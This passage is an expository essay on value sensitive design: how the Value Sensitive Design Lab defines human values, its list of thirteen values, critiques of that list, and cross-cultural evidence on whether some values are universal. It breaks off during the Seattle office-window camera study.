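# Human values in value sensitive design: the definition, the list and the question of universality

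## How the lab defines a value and why ethical values come first

Value sensitive design (VSD) is an approach to technology design that takes account of human values throughout the process. Batya Friedman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, developed it in the United States during the 1990s with the psychologist Peter Kahn and other colleagues. In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where the three founded the Value Sensitive Design Lab. The lab's account of values includes a definition, a list of thirteen values that designers often need to consider, and a claim that every culture shares certain values. The lab set out this claim in 2006 and has since softened it.

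In *Value Sensitive Design*, the lab's book-length account, Friedman and Hendry (2019) describe the gap they saw in the early 1990s. Philosophers of computer ethics and social scientists who studied computers in organisations were already writing about values, but they gave engineers little guidance. Researchers in computer-supported cooperative work and the largely Scandinavian participatory design movement did build systems with values in mind, but only for the workplace. Friedman wanted a method for any technology in any setting, so she needed a broad concept of value.

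### Stakeholders and investigations

A direct stakeholder uses a system or its output, as a doctor uses electronic medical records. An indirect stakeholder is affected by the system without using it, like the patient whose history the records hold. Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2006) complain in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* that designers of such records have often served doctors, hospitals and insurers with too little regard for the patient's privacy. The two terms refer to roles, so one person can hold both. For example, a police officer who films the street from her patrol car is a direct stakeholder, but she is an indirect one when a colleague's camera films her off duty.

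The lab divides the work into conceptual, technical and empirical investigations, and a project can begin with any of the three. A project on web cookies that began in 1999 included them all. Conceptual investigations analyse the values at stake, and in this one the team broke informed consent into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. Technical investigations study or build the technology. The team checked successive versions of two browsers against those criteria, found that in 1999, as in 1995, both accepted every cookie by default, and then redesigned a third browser. Empirical investigations study people. Trials during development led the team to add another criterion, minimal distraction, because users who face constant requests for consent may start to answer them without thinking.

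### Three versions of the definition

Friedman gave a first working definition in the introduction to a book she edited in 1997. She granted that every human activity reflects values in some sense. For example, she drank tea instead of soda and had recently gone to a Cézanne exhibition instead of a ball game. Her book would leave such personal values aside and deal mainly with human welfare and justice.

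She still declined to call her subject "moral values", for a reason she took from psychology. Elliot Turiel, with whom she had trained at Berkeley, sorts social judgements into three domains. In the moral domain, people judge what anyone ought to do and justify their judgements by appeal to justice, fairness, rights or welfare. The conventional domain covers shared ways of behaving that keep social life running smoothly. The personal domain covers whatever people regard as their own business.

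Friedman preferred the term "human values" to "moral values" because it leaves room for personal and conventional matters that become moral in a particular setting. In Friedman's example, most people in Western societies consider wearing a bathrobe a personal choice, but many would see wearing one to a dignitary's funeral as both a breach of convention and a moral wrong, because it shows disrespect. A designer who started from a list of moral values would have had no reason to think about clothing. Similarly, Friedman and colleagues give colour preferences in an interface as an example of a personal value, but the choice of colours becomes a moral matter if it leaves colour-blind users unable to read a warning.

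By 2006 Friedman and colleagues had broadened the definition of a value to "what a person or group of people consider important in life". They set aside the economic sense of the word, in which the value of a computer might be two thousand dollars, but the definition covered nearly everything else. Their examples include children, friendship, good science, clean air and morning tea. In 1997 Friedman had used tea as an example of what she would not discuss.

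Friedman and Hendry kept this breadth in 2019. They defined a value as "what is important to people in their lives" and added "with a focus on ethics and morality". Their book reached a second edition in 2026, and *About VSD*, a page on the lab's website, gives the 2019 wording as the current definition. A focus on ethics does not exclude other values, so tea still counts as a value, but the added words make the emphasis on ethics part of the definition. In 2006 that emphasis was one item in a separate list of the approach's features.

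### What "moral" means, and what coming first amounts to

Friedman and colleagues use "moral" for issues of fairness, justice, human welfare and virtue. They intend it to cover three kinds of ethical theory: deontology, which judges acts by duties and rights; consequentialism, which judges them by their results; and virtue ethics, which focuses on character. This definition is broader than Turiel's moral domain, which does not include virtue, and it groups together theories that often conflict over what to do.

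The lab also separates ethical values from usability. A usable system is easy to learn and use, behaves consistently and recovers well from errors. The lab borrows an example from the usability expert Jakob Nielsen, in which a government system checks claims for unemployment benefit by asking applicants a long series of personal questions and looking for inconsistencies in the answers. The system might do very well in usability tests, but some applicants would still find it unacceptable because it invades their privacy. The cookie project had the reverse problem, as its early versions supported informed consent but were awkward to use. The lab takes these cases as evidence that good usability does not ensure good ethics, so designers need to treat ethical values separately.

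Putting ethical values first means that designers must look for these values and spend time on them, but the definition doesn't require designers to favor these values when they conflict with others. Friedman and colleagues ask whether a moral value such as a right to privacy should carry more weight than an aesthetic preference, or even trump it, and they leave the answer to the conceptual investigation in each project.

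The same paper holds that facts alone do not yield values. Friedman and colleagues follow the philosopher G. E. Moore in treating it as a fallacy, the naturalistic fallacy, to infer how things ought to be from how they are. If a survey finds that nine in ten employees do not mind cameras in the corridor, it does not follow that the cameras are acceptable. In the paper's view, values also depend on human interests and desires within a culture. But interests and desires are facts about people too, and a survey can measure them, so something further has to separate the desires that deserve weight from those that do not.

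### The objection that VSD lacks an ethical standard

Several philosophers have argued that the lab never supplies this further thing. Friedman and Hendry acknowledge the complaint and name Anders Albrechtslund and Noëmi Manders-Huits among those who find the definition underspecified. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reports that Manders-Huits warned in 2011 that VSD risks the naturalistic fallacy when it relies on empirical findings to settle normative questions. The lab's own paper cautions against the same mistake. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren, a former visiting scholar at the lab, made a similar argument in 2018. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020) draws on these critics to argue that VSD is guided by stakeholders' values without asking whether people ought to hold them, and that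 it cannot justify a trade-off when values conflict.

Van de Poel's *Design for values* (2024) gives the clearest example of the first charge. Some people find it important to treat others differently because of their gender, race or age, but that does not make discrimination morally valuable. Under the 2006 definition, their preference is a value like any other. The 2019 wording includes a focus on ethics, which should at least make a designer doubt the preference, but it provides no test that would rule it out. Van de Poel would subject stakeholders' values to collective moral deliberation rather than leave the decision to designers or their clients.

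The lab has studied a case that illustrates the second charge, software that lets parents follow a teenager's movements by mobile phone. The parents care about safety and the teenager about independence. Both are values with ethical import, and the definition does not rank them. Friedman and Hendry concede that their work on stakeholders provides no principled framework for weighing one group's interests against another's, and they write that resolving such tensions is ultimately the designer's responsibility.

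Albrechtslund (2007), in *Ethics and technology design*, summarises a 2002 report in which the lab set out the features of its approach. One, in his paraphrase, was that VSD draws on ethical theory to maintain certain values "regardless of casual opinions". That would have been at least the beginning of a standard, but the eight features in the 2006 paper do not include it. Albrechtslund also worried that designers cannot predict how people will use what they make, a difficulty that a better ethical theory would not remove. His example was one of the lab's own projects, a large display that gave windowless offices a live view of a public plaza and so also let office workers watch the passers-by.

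### The reply, and how far it goes

Friedman and Hendry answer that the gap is deliberate. Moral philosophers are unlikely to settle their disagreements soon, and engineers keep building in the meantime. They therefore prescribe no theory for VSD and invite each project to bring its own, whether from Buddhism, care ethics, consequentialism or elsewhere. Their main example is Aimee van Wynsberghe's work on health care robots, which starts from care ethics, a tradition that treats relationships of care as central to moral life. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* (2022) describes her framework, which groups all care values under four elements: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. The designer then adjusts for the place (a hospital or a nursing home), the task (lifting or feeding a patient), the people involved, and whether the robot assists a carer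 or replaces one.

The reply succeeds to the extent that a project of this kind does have a standard, which can explain why a preference for the cheapest lifting robot should yield to a patient's need for attentive care. But the four elements can conflict. A machine may lift more competently than a tired nurse but respond less well to a frightened patient. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* identifies the framework's assumption that the four elements and close attention to context will together resolve any conflict. A case like this one gives reason to doubt that assumption.

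A larger weakness of the reply is that it lets design teams choose the theory that should constrain their own judgement. Two teams could study the same robot and patients, adopt different theories and reach opposite designs, and both would have followed VSD correctly. VSD also does not require a team to adopt a theory at all. Cociancig and Heuer found 474 studies published between 2000 and 2024 with "value sensitive design" in the abstract, and kept 37 that applied the method to artificial intelligence. Only two of the 37 derived their values from an explicit ethical theory.

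That count probably makes practice look worse than it is. Cociancig and Heuer left out studies that extend VSD or incorporate it into their own methods, and those studies are the most likely to add an ethical theory. Their 37 studies also include Mary Cummings's work on a missile control interface, which is not one of the two counted, although Friedman and Hendry cite it as an application of just war theory. A looser criterion would raise the number, but it would have to be much higher to show that projects usually bring the ethical theory the reply relies on.

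The lab's approach still has two points in its favour. First, its rule that designers must consider everyone a technology significantly affects is already a moral commitment, and Friedman and Hendry present it as a check on the process. In Van de Poel's example, the people who would suffer the discrimination are stakeholders too, and a designer who ignored them would be doing VSD badly. The rule requires the designer to consider them, though not to decide in their favour. Second, people who disagree about values can often agree on a feature in practice. A home system that runs the dishwasher at off-peak hours, for example, suits both those who want to save money and those who want to save energy, so nobody needs to rank the two values. This does not help the parents and the teenager, who disagree about the feature itself.

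### Whether moral philosophy changes the values people find

In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2022) studied whether it matters which ethical theory a project brings. Their participants were 71 master's students in information systems. In one semester, 36 students worked alone on fictitious products, 24 on a smart teddy bear and 12 on an app for bicycle couriers. In the next, 35 worked in pairs on a real telemedicine platform. All were taught the basics of utilitarianism (the best-known form of consequentialism), virtue ethics and deontology, and then applied each theory to their product. They listed the product's consequences for direct and indirect stakeholders, then its effects on people's character, and finally which of their own maxims it would foster or harm, counting only maxims they would want as universal laws.

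The students produced 1,471 ideas, and two coders judged that 1,264 of them concerned values or virtues. Utilitarianism yielded the most, 583, compared with 386 for virtue ethics and 295 for deontology. Almost half of the utilitarian ideas (47.3%) were instrumental values such as efficiency, which are good as a means to something else. Deontology had the largest share of intrinsic values, those that are good in themselves, at 56.9%. Freedom and equality came up in the deontological analysis but seldom in the other two. Two thirds of the ideas from virtue ethics were virtues, and they included 44 of the 47 virtues found in the whole study.

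The study's design guaranteed some of these results. Students named virtues because the researchers asked about virtues. Deontology always came last, after students had given the obvious answers, and many simply repeated privacy. Every student used all three theories, so the study had no comparison group and cannot show that moral philosophy improves on ordinary VSD. It does show that different ethical questions bring out different values, which strengthens the objection. A team that picked utilitarianism alone would have missed most of the virtues and had no way of noticing. Bednar and Spiekermann recommend using several theories together, which is sensible for finding values but does not solve the problem of ranking them.

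### Nonhuman stakeholders

Across all three theories, the study found only one environmental value, a greener city with bicycles instead of delivery cars. Bednar and Spiekermann suggest that traditional ethics has always focused more on human beings than on nature. The lab's definition of a value as something important to people has the same focus.

Friedman and Hendry admit this and put forward four kinds of nonhuman entity for consideration: other species, superorganisms, the Earth and social robots. They distinguish a homocentric view, on which such things matter for what they offer human beings, from a biocentric view, on which all living things matter in themselves. They choose neither and call the whole matter an open question. The book already treats some animals as direct stakeholders, such as snow leopards that wear tracking collars so that wardens can protect them from poachers.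 But by the book's definition a leopard cannot have values, and its interests enter only if some person thinks them important. The lab now describes its aim as the flourishing of all stakeholders, human and beyond human, but the definition in *About VSD* still refers only to people.

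## The list of thirteen values and how it is used in design

If a value is whatever people consider important in life, a designer has no obvious place to start. Friedman and colleagues therefore included a table of thirteen values with ethical import in their 2006 paper. They chose values that system design often affects, and offer the table as a heuristic for thinking about what a project might involve. The definitions are paraphrased here.

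| Value | Definition |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | Physical, material and psychological well-being |
| Ownership and property | A right to possess an object or information, use and manage it, earn income from it and bequeath it |
| Privacy | An individual's claim or right to decide what information about them others may receive |
| Freedom from bias | Absence of systematic unfairness to individuals or groups, whether its source is society, the technology or the way people come to use it |
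| Universal usability | Success for everyone in using information technology |
| Trust | Expectations between people who can show good will, feel vulnerable and experience betrayal |
| Autonomy | The ability to decide, plan and act in ways one believes will serve one's goals |
| Informed consent | Voluntary agreement by a competent person who has received and understood the relevant information |
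| Accountability | Properties that let others trace an action to the particular person, people or institution behind it |
| Courtesy | Politeness and consideration towards people |
| Identity | People's understanding of who they are over time, including what changes and what stays the same |
| Calmness | A peaceful and composed state of mind |
| Environmental sustainability | Keeping ecosystems able to meet present needs without compromising future generations |

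### Where the entries came from

Friedman and Kahn listed twelve values in 2003, and the 2006 paper added courtesy. The first nine entries in the table, from human welfare to accountability, come from moral theories of duty and of consequences. The lab chose the other four for their relevance to system design. The 2003 list included only three of these four, which Friedman and Kahn called nontraditional values for human-computer interaction.

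None of the nine values comes from virtue ethics, although the 2006 paper counts virtue as part of morality. This is a large gap, because virtues made up about two fifths of the 113 distinct values that students named in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*. Some students thought a polite smart teddy bear might teach a child kindness, while others worried that a child who always had a digital companion might lose courage. Courtesy is the closest thing to a virtue on the lab's list, but the lab defines it as a way of treating people rather than a trait of character.

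The lab acknowledges that the values on the list overlap. Informed consent, for example, protects privacy and also supports autonomy and trust. The lab still lists overlapping values separately because each has its own literature and vocabulary. The list is also incomplete. Friedman and colleagues name nineteen other candidates, including respect, friendship and musicality, and doubt that any list could be complete, at least within a paper.

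In the lab's suggested procedure, designers identify the stakeholders, work out how the technology might benefit or harm each group, and then match those benefits and harms to values, which the list is meant to help them do. Sometimes the match is obvious, as when an invasion of privacy is matched to privacy, but other cases are less direct. If a live view of a plaza improves the mood of someone in a windowless office, the lab suggests this could affect psychological welfare, physical health, creativity and productivity. The first two come under human welfare, but creativity and productivity are not on the list.

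### What the definitions leave out

The lab's definition of accountability covers only traceability. Suppose a hospital's software records which nurse changed a patient's dose. This meets the definition even if nobody has to explain the change and the patient has no way to challenge it. Most people would expect an accountable hospital to provide both an explanation and a way to challenge the change. The definition also requires that an action be traced "uniquely" to those responsible, which is hard when a failure results from small decisions by dozens of people.

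The lab's own work on UrbanSim, a simulation that forecasts how cities will develop over twenty years or more, used a broader idea of accountability than the definition in the table. The team wanted people affected by planning decisions to be able to check that the simulation reflected their values, judge its validity and decide how far to rely on it. It published the source code and bug reports, and set up a real traffic light in the laboratory that turned red when new code failed a test. Tracing a faulty line of code to its programmer would satisfy the table's definition but would not help a resident decide whether to believe a forecast about a new freeway.

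The lab defines privacy as an individual's control over information. This definition fits one of the lab's own examples, an older person who is happy for relatives to know that visitors come but not who they are. It fits less well when an intrusion reveals no information, as when a device keeps interrupting a family dinner. It also leaves out groups, even though statistics about a neighbourhood can damage the reputation of everyone who lives there without identifying anyone.

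Anyone in the plaza could already see the people walking through it, and the definition does not settle whether those people also had a claim over their image on an office screen. The researchers surveyed 750 passers-by and interviewed 30 in depth. A designer could not have learned from the definition what they found, which was that more women than men were concerned about privacy, regardless of whether the image would appear nearby or in Tokyo, or be seen by one person or millions.

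Precise definitions do help designers see when they are using the same word for different things. The lab treats trust as a relationship between people, so by its definition a user trusts the people behind a browser, not the browser itself. *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report by a US expert board, used the word for systems that perform as expected in matters such as security and reliability. Two teams using these different definitions could both say they were designing for trust while working on different problems.

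Some of the definitions are carelessly worded. The lab's text for freedom from bias describes systematic unfairness, which is the bias itself. Friedman and Hendry's 2019 reprint of the table omits the reference to future generations from the definition of environmental sustainability, probably through an editing error. This removes the main point of the idea, because the shorter version, read literally, would allow a technology to exhaust a water supply as long as it met present needs.

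### Informed consent in web browsers

The cookie project shows how much work it can take to design for one value on the list. Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's computer, often to recognise the visitor later. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues began with informed consent because they saw a mismatch between what websites did and what people wanted. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of websites collecting identifying information neither told users nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll the same year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask.

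The team drew its five criteria partly from the Belmont Report, a set of American ethical guidelines for research on human subjects:

- **Disclosure:** the user receives accurate information about the likely benefits and harms.
- **Comprehension:** the user interprets that information correctly.
- **Voluntariness:** nobody controls or coerces the user's choice.
- **Competence:** the user has the mental, emotional and physical capacities that consent requires.
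- **Agreement:** the user has a clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw later.

In *Cookies and web browser design*, Millett, Friedman and Felten then used these criteria to judge how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed between 1995 and 1999. They concluded that cookie technology had improved but problems remained, and they proposed remedies for six of them. By 1999 users could see more about cookies and had more ways to refuse them. But the browsers still did not explain what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring, so they fell short on disclosure. Internet Explorer made users decline cookies from third parties one at a time. Neither browser told users when or why a site was about to use a cookie, as distinct from storing one. This matters for agreement because people can hardly withdraw consent to something they do not know is happening.

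The team's redesign of Mozilla, an open-source browser, added a sidebar that showed each cookie as a site set it, with third-party cookies in red and others in green. Users could ignore the sidebar or click on an entry to learn about that cookie and manage it. Because the sidebar didn't interrupt people's reading, it fits the sixth criterion, minimal distraction, which came out of the trials. The team feared that users would answer requests by rote, and that users numbed by trivial requests would pay too little attention to a serious one.

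The 2006 table still defines informed consent by the original five criteria, although the same paper describes the sixth. A designer who relied on the table could build a browser that interrupted users on every page, believe it met the definition, and repeat a problem the lab had already found. The project is good evidence for analysing a value carefully and then testing the analysis with users. It is weaker evidence on whether a list helps designers discover values, because the team already knew which value it wanted to study.

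### The objection to starting from a list

In *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Shehan Poole and Susan Wyche made the main objection to the list. They argued that designers who start with a set of named values tend to interpret whatever they study in terms of those values. For example, a designer with privacy in mind will ask people about privacy and conclude from their answers that privacy is what matters. They proposed that designers should first find out which values people express in their own settings, and supported this with studies that used photographs to prompt interviews.

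One of the cases grew out of *Designs on Dignity*, in which Le Dantec and Edwards (2008) studied what it means to be homeless in a large American city and how technology, from mobile phones to bus passes, affects homeless people's daily lives. A designer working from the list might have treated a phone for homeless people mainly as a matter of universal usability, asking whether they could get one and use it. Dignity is not on the list. A defender of the list could place it under human welfare or courtesy, but neither definition would prompt a designer to ask whether using a service marks someone out as homeless.

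Another case concerned RFID tags, which are built into items such as access cards and shop goods and can be scanned by radio without contact. In *Reflecting on the invisible*, Poole, Le Dantec and colleagues asked people about the technology, which many had not knowingly used or did not fully understand. They found that people held a range of "folk theories" about how it works and associated it with certain social groups. The list would probably have led a designer to ask about privacy, and rightly so. But someone who believes that a tag in a coat can be followed across a city has a different worry from someone who thinks it works only at the shop door. Designers need to know what people believe about a technology before they can tell what a concern for privacy means in practice.

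These studies give good reason to talk to people early. They are weaker evidence that a list does harm, because they did not compare designers who used one with designers who did not. The lab's procedure also partly protects against the problem, because designers consider stakeholders, benefits and harms before they match values. But the lab also allows a project to start from a value, as the cookie project did, and a designer who knows the thirteen values may already have them in mind when deciding what counts as a harm.

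The lab's own projects can go well beyond the list, as UrbanSim did. The team committed itself to fairness, accountability and democracy, but treated the values of the people affected as a separate and much wider set. These included walkable neighbourhoods, freight transport, affordable housing, room for businesses to expand and minimal government intervention. The team built a web interface where people could choose the indicators that mattered to them, such as the area of rural land lost to development each year. It had selected the available indicators from research on environmental values, community projects and policy literature, so people were still choosing from a list, though a much longer one that was specific to cities.

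### One value, several meanings

A list can also hide disagreement about the values it does include. In *Augmenting Photo Elicitation Methods*, Figoli, Arzberger and colleagues (2025) studied this with researchers from Delft University of Technology and the Politecnico di Milano. Older photo-interview methods depend on what participants can photograph, so someone in a city who associates peace with wild nature may struggle to take a suitable picture. Figoli and colleagues used an AI image generator instead of photography.

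Six PhD students each took part in a session of about twenty minutes. They defined well-being and picked three keywords. A researcher put the keywords into a prompt that produced four images. The students described the images, related them to their own memories and feelings, and chose new keywords. After three rounds, they looked at all twelve images and defined well-being again.

Five of the six students began with physical and mental well-being, which is close to the lab's definition of human welfare. Their final definitions had much less in common. One student's definition changed from feeling well in body and mind to a "systemic thing" that included the natural environment and the people in the student's community. Others ended with freedom and tranquillity, or with being capable and socially connected. If a design team had only asked these students whether well-being mattered, it might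 have recorded agreement and missed these differences.

The images may have created some of the differences, though. Each prompt asked for a "poetic scene" in an expressionist style, with settings that encouraged unusual results. A striking picture could give someone an idea they would not otherwise have had, a risk the researchers acknowledge. They had no control group, recruited the students from their own professional network and tested only one value. The way six people reconsidered well-being during a short interview also cannot establish what it means to them in daily life.

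Because the study also began with a named value, it supports only a modest criticism of lists, that a shared word can hide different meanings. It leaves open whether designers should do without them. Figoli and colleagues also describe earlier research that compared photo interviews with a standard values questionnaire. The photo interviews produced richer descriptions of values in context but showed less clearly how people trade one value against another, which designers also need to know.

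### The lab's defence of lists

Friedman and Hendry accept much of the objection. They write that any list risks privileging the values on it, and the groups who see their concerns reflected there, over others. They also consider letting each group of stakeholders draw up its own list. But they think that if no values were named, designers would have to find and define values from scratch for every project, and would lose a chance to establish that values deserve attention. Losing that chance seemed especially serious in 2003, when human values received few resources in technology design.

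Friedman and Hendry also correct a sentence from the 2003 text, in which Friedman and Kahn wrote that including the twelve values suggested "they have a distinct claim on resources in the design process". Readers could easily take "they" to mean those twelve, which would make the list a statement of priority. Friedman and Hendry call the wording ambiguous and say "they" was meant to refer to human values in general. The correction removes any formal privilege for the listed values, but if naming a value helps to make it legitimate, as the lab argues, they keep a practical advantage over unlisted values such as solidarity.

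Friedman and Hendry compare the question with a dispute over the capabilities approach, which judges how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be. Drawing on a 2011 account by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, they report that Martha Nussbaum supports a well-defined list of capabilities that every country should write into its constitution. Amartya Sen has been less definite, but commentators take him to hold that each group should choose and weigh capabilities for itself. The lab offers a list, as Nussbaum does, but lets each project choose its values, as Sen would. Because nobody has to follow the list, writing it requires less authority than writing a constitution, but companies are also free to ignore it.

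### What the comparison with open elicitation suggests

The students in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* worked without a list, so their results give some idea of what designers find on their own. Most of the frequently mentioned values were specific to one product. The study compared the results with eleven themes that a 2019 review had found in 84 documents on AI ethics. The students raised all eleven for each product, except transparency for the teddy bear and environmental sustainability for the telemedicine platform. They also raised many other values. This supports Le Dantec and colleagues, since a short list covers only a small part of what people can identify when they think about a particular technology.

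The same results show the weakness of working without a list. Privacy, health and knowledge came up repeatedly for all three products, which suggests that the students relied on familiar values they brought with them. About half of their ideas concerned the individual and about a tenth were social, while almost none concerned the environment. The lab's list includes environmental sustainability, so students using it would at least have seen the environment named as a value. No group in the study worked from the list, so it is unknown whether they would have done anything useful with it.

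At twenty minutes per value, the image method would also need more than four hours with each participant to cover all thirteen values, plus time to analyse the transcripts. Designers with limited time have to decide which values to explore in that depth, and existing definitions can help them choose.

On balance, the evidence favours asking the people concerned what they value first, then using the list as a check. Designers who start with the list risk hearing only about the values on it, but without any list they may overlook a concern as important as the environment. A team designing the teddy bear, for example, could ask families about their hopes and fears, then go through the thirteen values to see which ones nobody had mentioned. This might lead the team to ask what happens to the toy's battery and electronics when the child outgrows it.

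## The claim that some values are universal, and the evidence for it

In 2006 Friedman and colleagues gave eight features of VSD, the last of which is that it builds on "the psychological proposition that certain values are universally held". Knowing that some values matter everywhere would help a company selling the teddy bear in thirty countries. Its design team could ask families in its own city what they care about, but it could hardly question families in every country.

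"Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems" claims that only certain values are universal, since others clearly belong to particular cultures, and that the way a universal value plays out can vary considerably between cultures and periods. It does not say which of the thirteen values on its list are universal. Privacy is the only one it defends by name, citing research on its importance in all cultures and its deep connection with self-identity. Some of the others are unlikely to be universal. Universal usability, for instance, cannot have mattered to societies that had no information technology.

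### Privacy without separate rooms

Friedman and colleagues use privacy in an igloo as an example of a shared value that takes different forms. Inuit living in an igloo have conventions that ensure some privacy, whereas people in most Western cultures get it from separate rooms. Friedman and colleagues do not describe the conventions, but one might be that people look away while somebody dresses. An observer would find privacy in both homes if they defined it as some way of keeping others at a distance, but would find none in the igloo if they defined it as a room with a door.

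They conclude from this that people generally see more cultural variation when they describe a value more concretely, in terms of particular acts, and more of what cultures share when they describe it more abstractly. Designers should work at both levels. For example, a team that makes home cameras might assume that people everywhere want some control over who sees them, and then find out which rooms, hours and viewers matter in each country.

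### What would count against the claim

The rule is partly a matter of logic, because a description with fewer conditions fits more cases. Even universal usability starts to look universal if it means only that people should be able to use the tools their community depends on. This makes the claim of universality easy to defend, because whenever an anthropologist reports a society without a certain value, a defender can describe the value more abstractly until the description fits that society.

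The remedy is to define the value before looking at the evidence. The lab's own list defines privacy as an individual's claim to decide what others may learn about them. If elders in some society were allowed to pass on anything they knew about a young person, and the young people saw nothing wrong with it, that would count against the claim that privacy, so defined, is universal. The igloo example does not meet the definition as it stands, because it concerns space more than information. Researchers would also have to ask people why they follow a convention. People might look away to show respect or avoid quarrels, which would be poor evidence that they value privacy.

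*Privacy in the United States*, a three-year study of how Americans think about privacy and achieve it, describes privacy as "an extremely cultured concept" and limits its conclusions to that country. The lab expects cultures to differ mainly in how they achieve privacy. If the concept itself also differs, defining privacy more abstractly may not identify anything that cultures share. A study of one country cannot settle whether the concept differs, but its cautious conclusions are a reason not to assume that other cultures share the American concept.

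### Held everywhere or valid everywhere

Friedman and colleagues add that their proposition is empirical, "not a philosophical one", and rests on a large amount of psychological and anthropological data. A June 2003 draft of the paper lacks this sentence and the explicit statement that some values belong to particular cultures. It does contain the same proposition, already limited to "certain values", along with the igloo and the rule about abstraction. The additions therefore leave the claim unchanged, but they rule out reading it as a claim that all values are universal or as a claim about what is right.

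In their 2003 handbook chapter, Friedman and Kahn claim that values such as human welfare and justice have moral standing whether or not a particular person or group upholds them. Friedman repeated this in a short text on VSD for *Liberating Voices*, a 2008 collection on communication and social change, with slavery as the example. Slavery does not become morally acceptable because a group believes in it and practises it.

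Whether a value is universally held is a separate question from whether it is valid. If every society had accepted slavery, their agreement would not have made it right, and to think it would is the naturalistic fallacy that the lab warns against. If slavery is wrong, it was wrong even in societies where few free people objected to it. Anthropologists could therefore confirm or refute the 2006 proposition without proving or disproving the moral claim.

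The slavery example shows that a group's approval does not settle a moral question, which most people would grant. Friedman concludes more than this from the example, but it does not show what gives human dignity its standing. To explain that, the lab would need the kind of ethical theory it declines to prescribe.

The two claims also have different implications for designers. Suppose a firm wants software to manage workers bound to an employer by debt, in a place where most people accept the arrangement. If freedom from bondage is universally held as a value, the designer can expect the workers to object when asked in private. If it is universally valid, the designer has a reason to refuse the job even if the workers do not object.

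### Children's judgements in several countries

Friedman and colleagues cite two works by Turiel and one by Kahn for the empirical proposition, without describing the data. Much of Turiel's evidence comes from interviews in which a researcher asks a child whether it would be all right to hit someone if the school had no rule against it, or if the teacher allowed it. Children usually answer that hitting would still be wrong, but that whether it is all right to call a teacher by first name depends on the rule. Researchers found broadly the same distinction among Ijo children in Nigeria in 1986 and Korean children in 1987.

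Kahn's book *The Human Relationship with Nature* (1999) collects interviews about the environment, some of which he conducted with Friedman. The participants included 72 children from a poor Black neighbourhood in Houston, 44 children from the city of Manaus and a small town on the Rio Negro in Brazil, and 120 students in Lisbon. In all three countries, most thought it wrong to throw rubbish into the local waterway. They mainly cited harm to people, and far fewer said that nature matters in itself.

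This is reasonable evidence that children in very different circumstances care about harm and can tell it apart from breaking a rule. It bears on human welfare and, in Kahn's case, on the environment, but has little to do with informed consent, accountability or most of the other values on the list. The United States, Brazil and Portugal also share much religious and political history.

The method may make people's reasoning look more alike than it is. Researchers in this tradition sort answers into categories such as welfare and justice using coding manuals, which they often adapt from one another. Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) explain in *The Watcher and the Watched* that their "theoretical commitments" helped them decide when an answer could reasonably fit more than one category. This practice is open and sensible within one study, but it carries a risk across cultures because a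 scheme built around welfare and justice has no obvious place for an answer about purity or a family's standing.

### The challenge from India

For *Culture and Moral Development* (1987), Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller presented 39 short cases to children and adults in Bhubaneswar, a temple town in eastern India, and in the Hyde Park area of Chicago. The Indian participants were Brahmans and members of the castes then called untouchable.

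The two populations agreed on some cases, such as that it is wrong to kick a sleeping dog, but disagreed sharply on others. Many Indians considered it a serious wrong for a widow to eat fish, or for an eldest son to have his hair cut and eat chicken the day after his father died. Americans saw no moral issue in either. Americans condemned a husband who beat his wife for going to the cinema without permission, but many Indians did not. The Indian participants also tended to treat rules about food and mourning as binding, rather than as conventions a community could change. This directly challenged Turiel, who expected people everywhere to separate morality from convention.

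Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in the same volume. They pointed out that people in Bhubaneswar believed a widow who ate fish would offend her husband's spirit and bring suffering on herself. Anyone who believed that and cared about harm would condemn the meal. On this reading, Indians and Americans disagree about what happens after death but share the value of avoiding harm.

The reply works well for the fish but less well for the beating, where both sides can see the harm. Turiel's later work offers a different answer, that people who benefit from an unjust practice are more inclined to support it than its victims are. Friedman, Kahn and colleagues take this up in *The Watcher and the Watched*, which also cites a 1994 study by Cecilia Wainryb and Turiel of Druze communities in Israel. Many women in those communities judged men's control over them unfair, although they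 often expected to comply. A researcher who reported only the accepted practice would have missed that objection. The finding makes it harder to say what a culture values. This is also a problem for the lab, because a value "held in every culture" may be one that half the people in some cultures reject.

A good test of the first reply is to ask people about acts they consider harmless. Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Helena Koller and Maria Dias did this in *Affect, Culture, and Morality* (1993) with 360 children and adults in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities. In one story, a family eats its pet dog after a car has killed it. Many participants, especially poorer ones, called such acts wrong while accepting that nobody was hurt. So a concern with harm does not explain all moral judgement. Social class also made a large difference within each country, which counts against treating a nation as a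 single culture.

More recent work gives the universal claim better support. For *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours, dividing resources fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. They chose the seven behaviours in advance, so the records could have contradicted their hypothesis. But not every behaviour appeared in every society's records, and those records reflect what visiting ethnographers noticed. The seven overlap with the lab's list on property and fairness but do not include privacy. They do include deference to superiors, which slaveholders also approved of, and this shows again that wide approval is not enough to make a value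 valid.

### Cameras in Seattle and Stockholm

The lab's own cross-cultural evidence on privacy grew out of its office-window project. In the Seattle study, a camera on the roof of a university building sent its picture to a 50-inch screen covering an office window. Passers-by learned from the questionnaire that someone in the office could recognise their faces and gestures. Of the 750 people surveyed, 53% were surprised and 22% thought the display violated their privacy.

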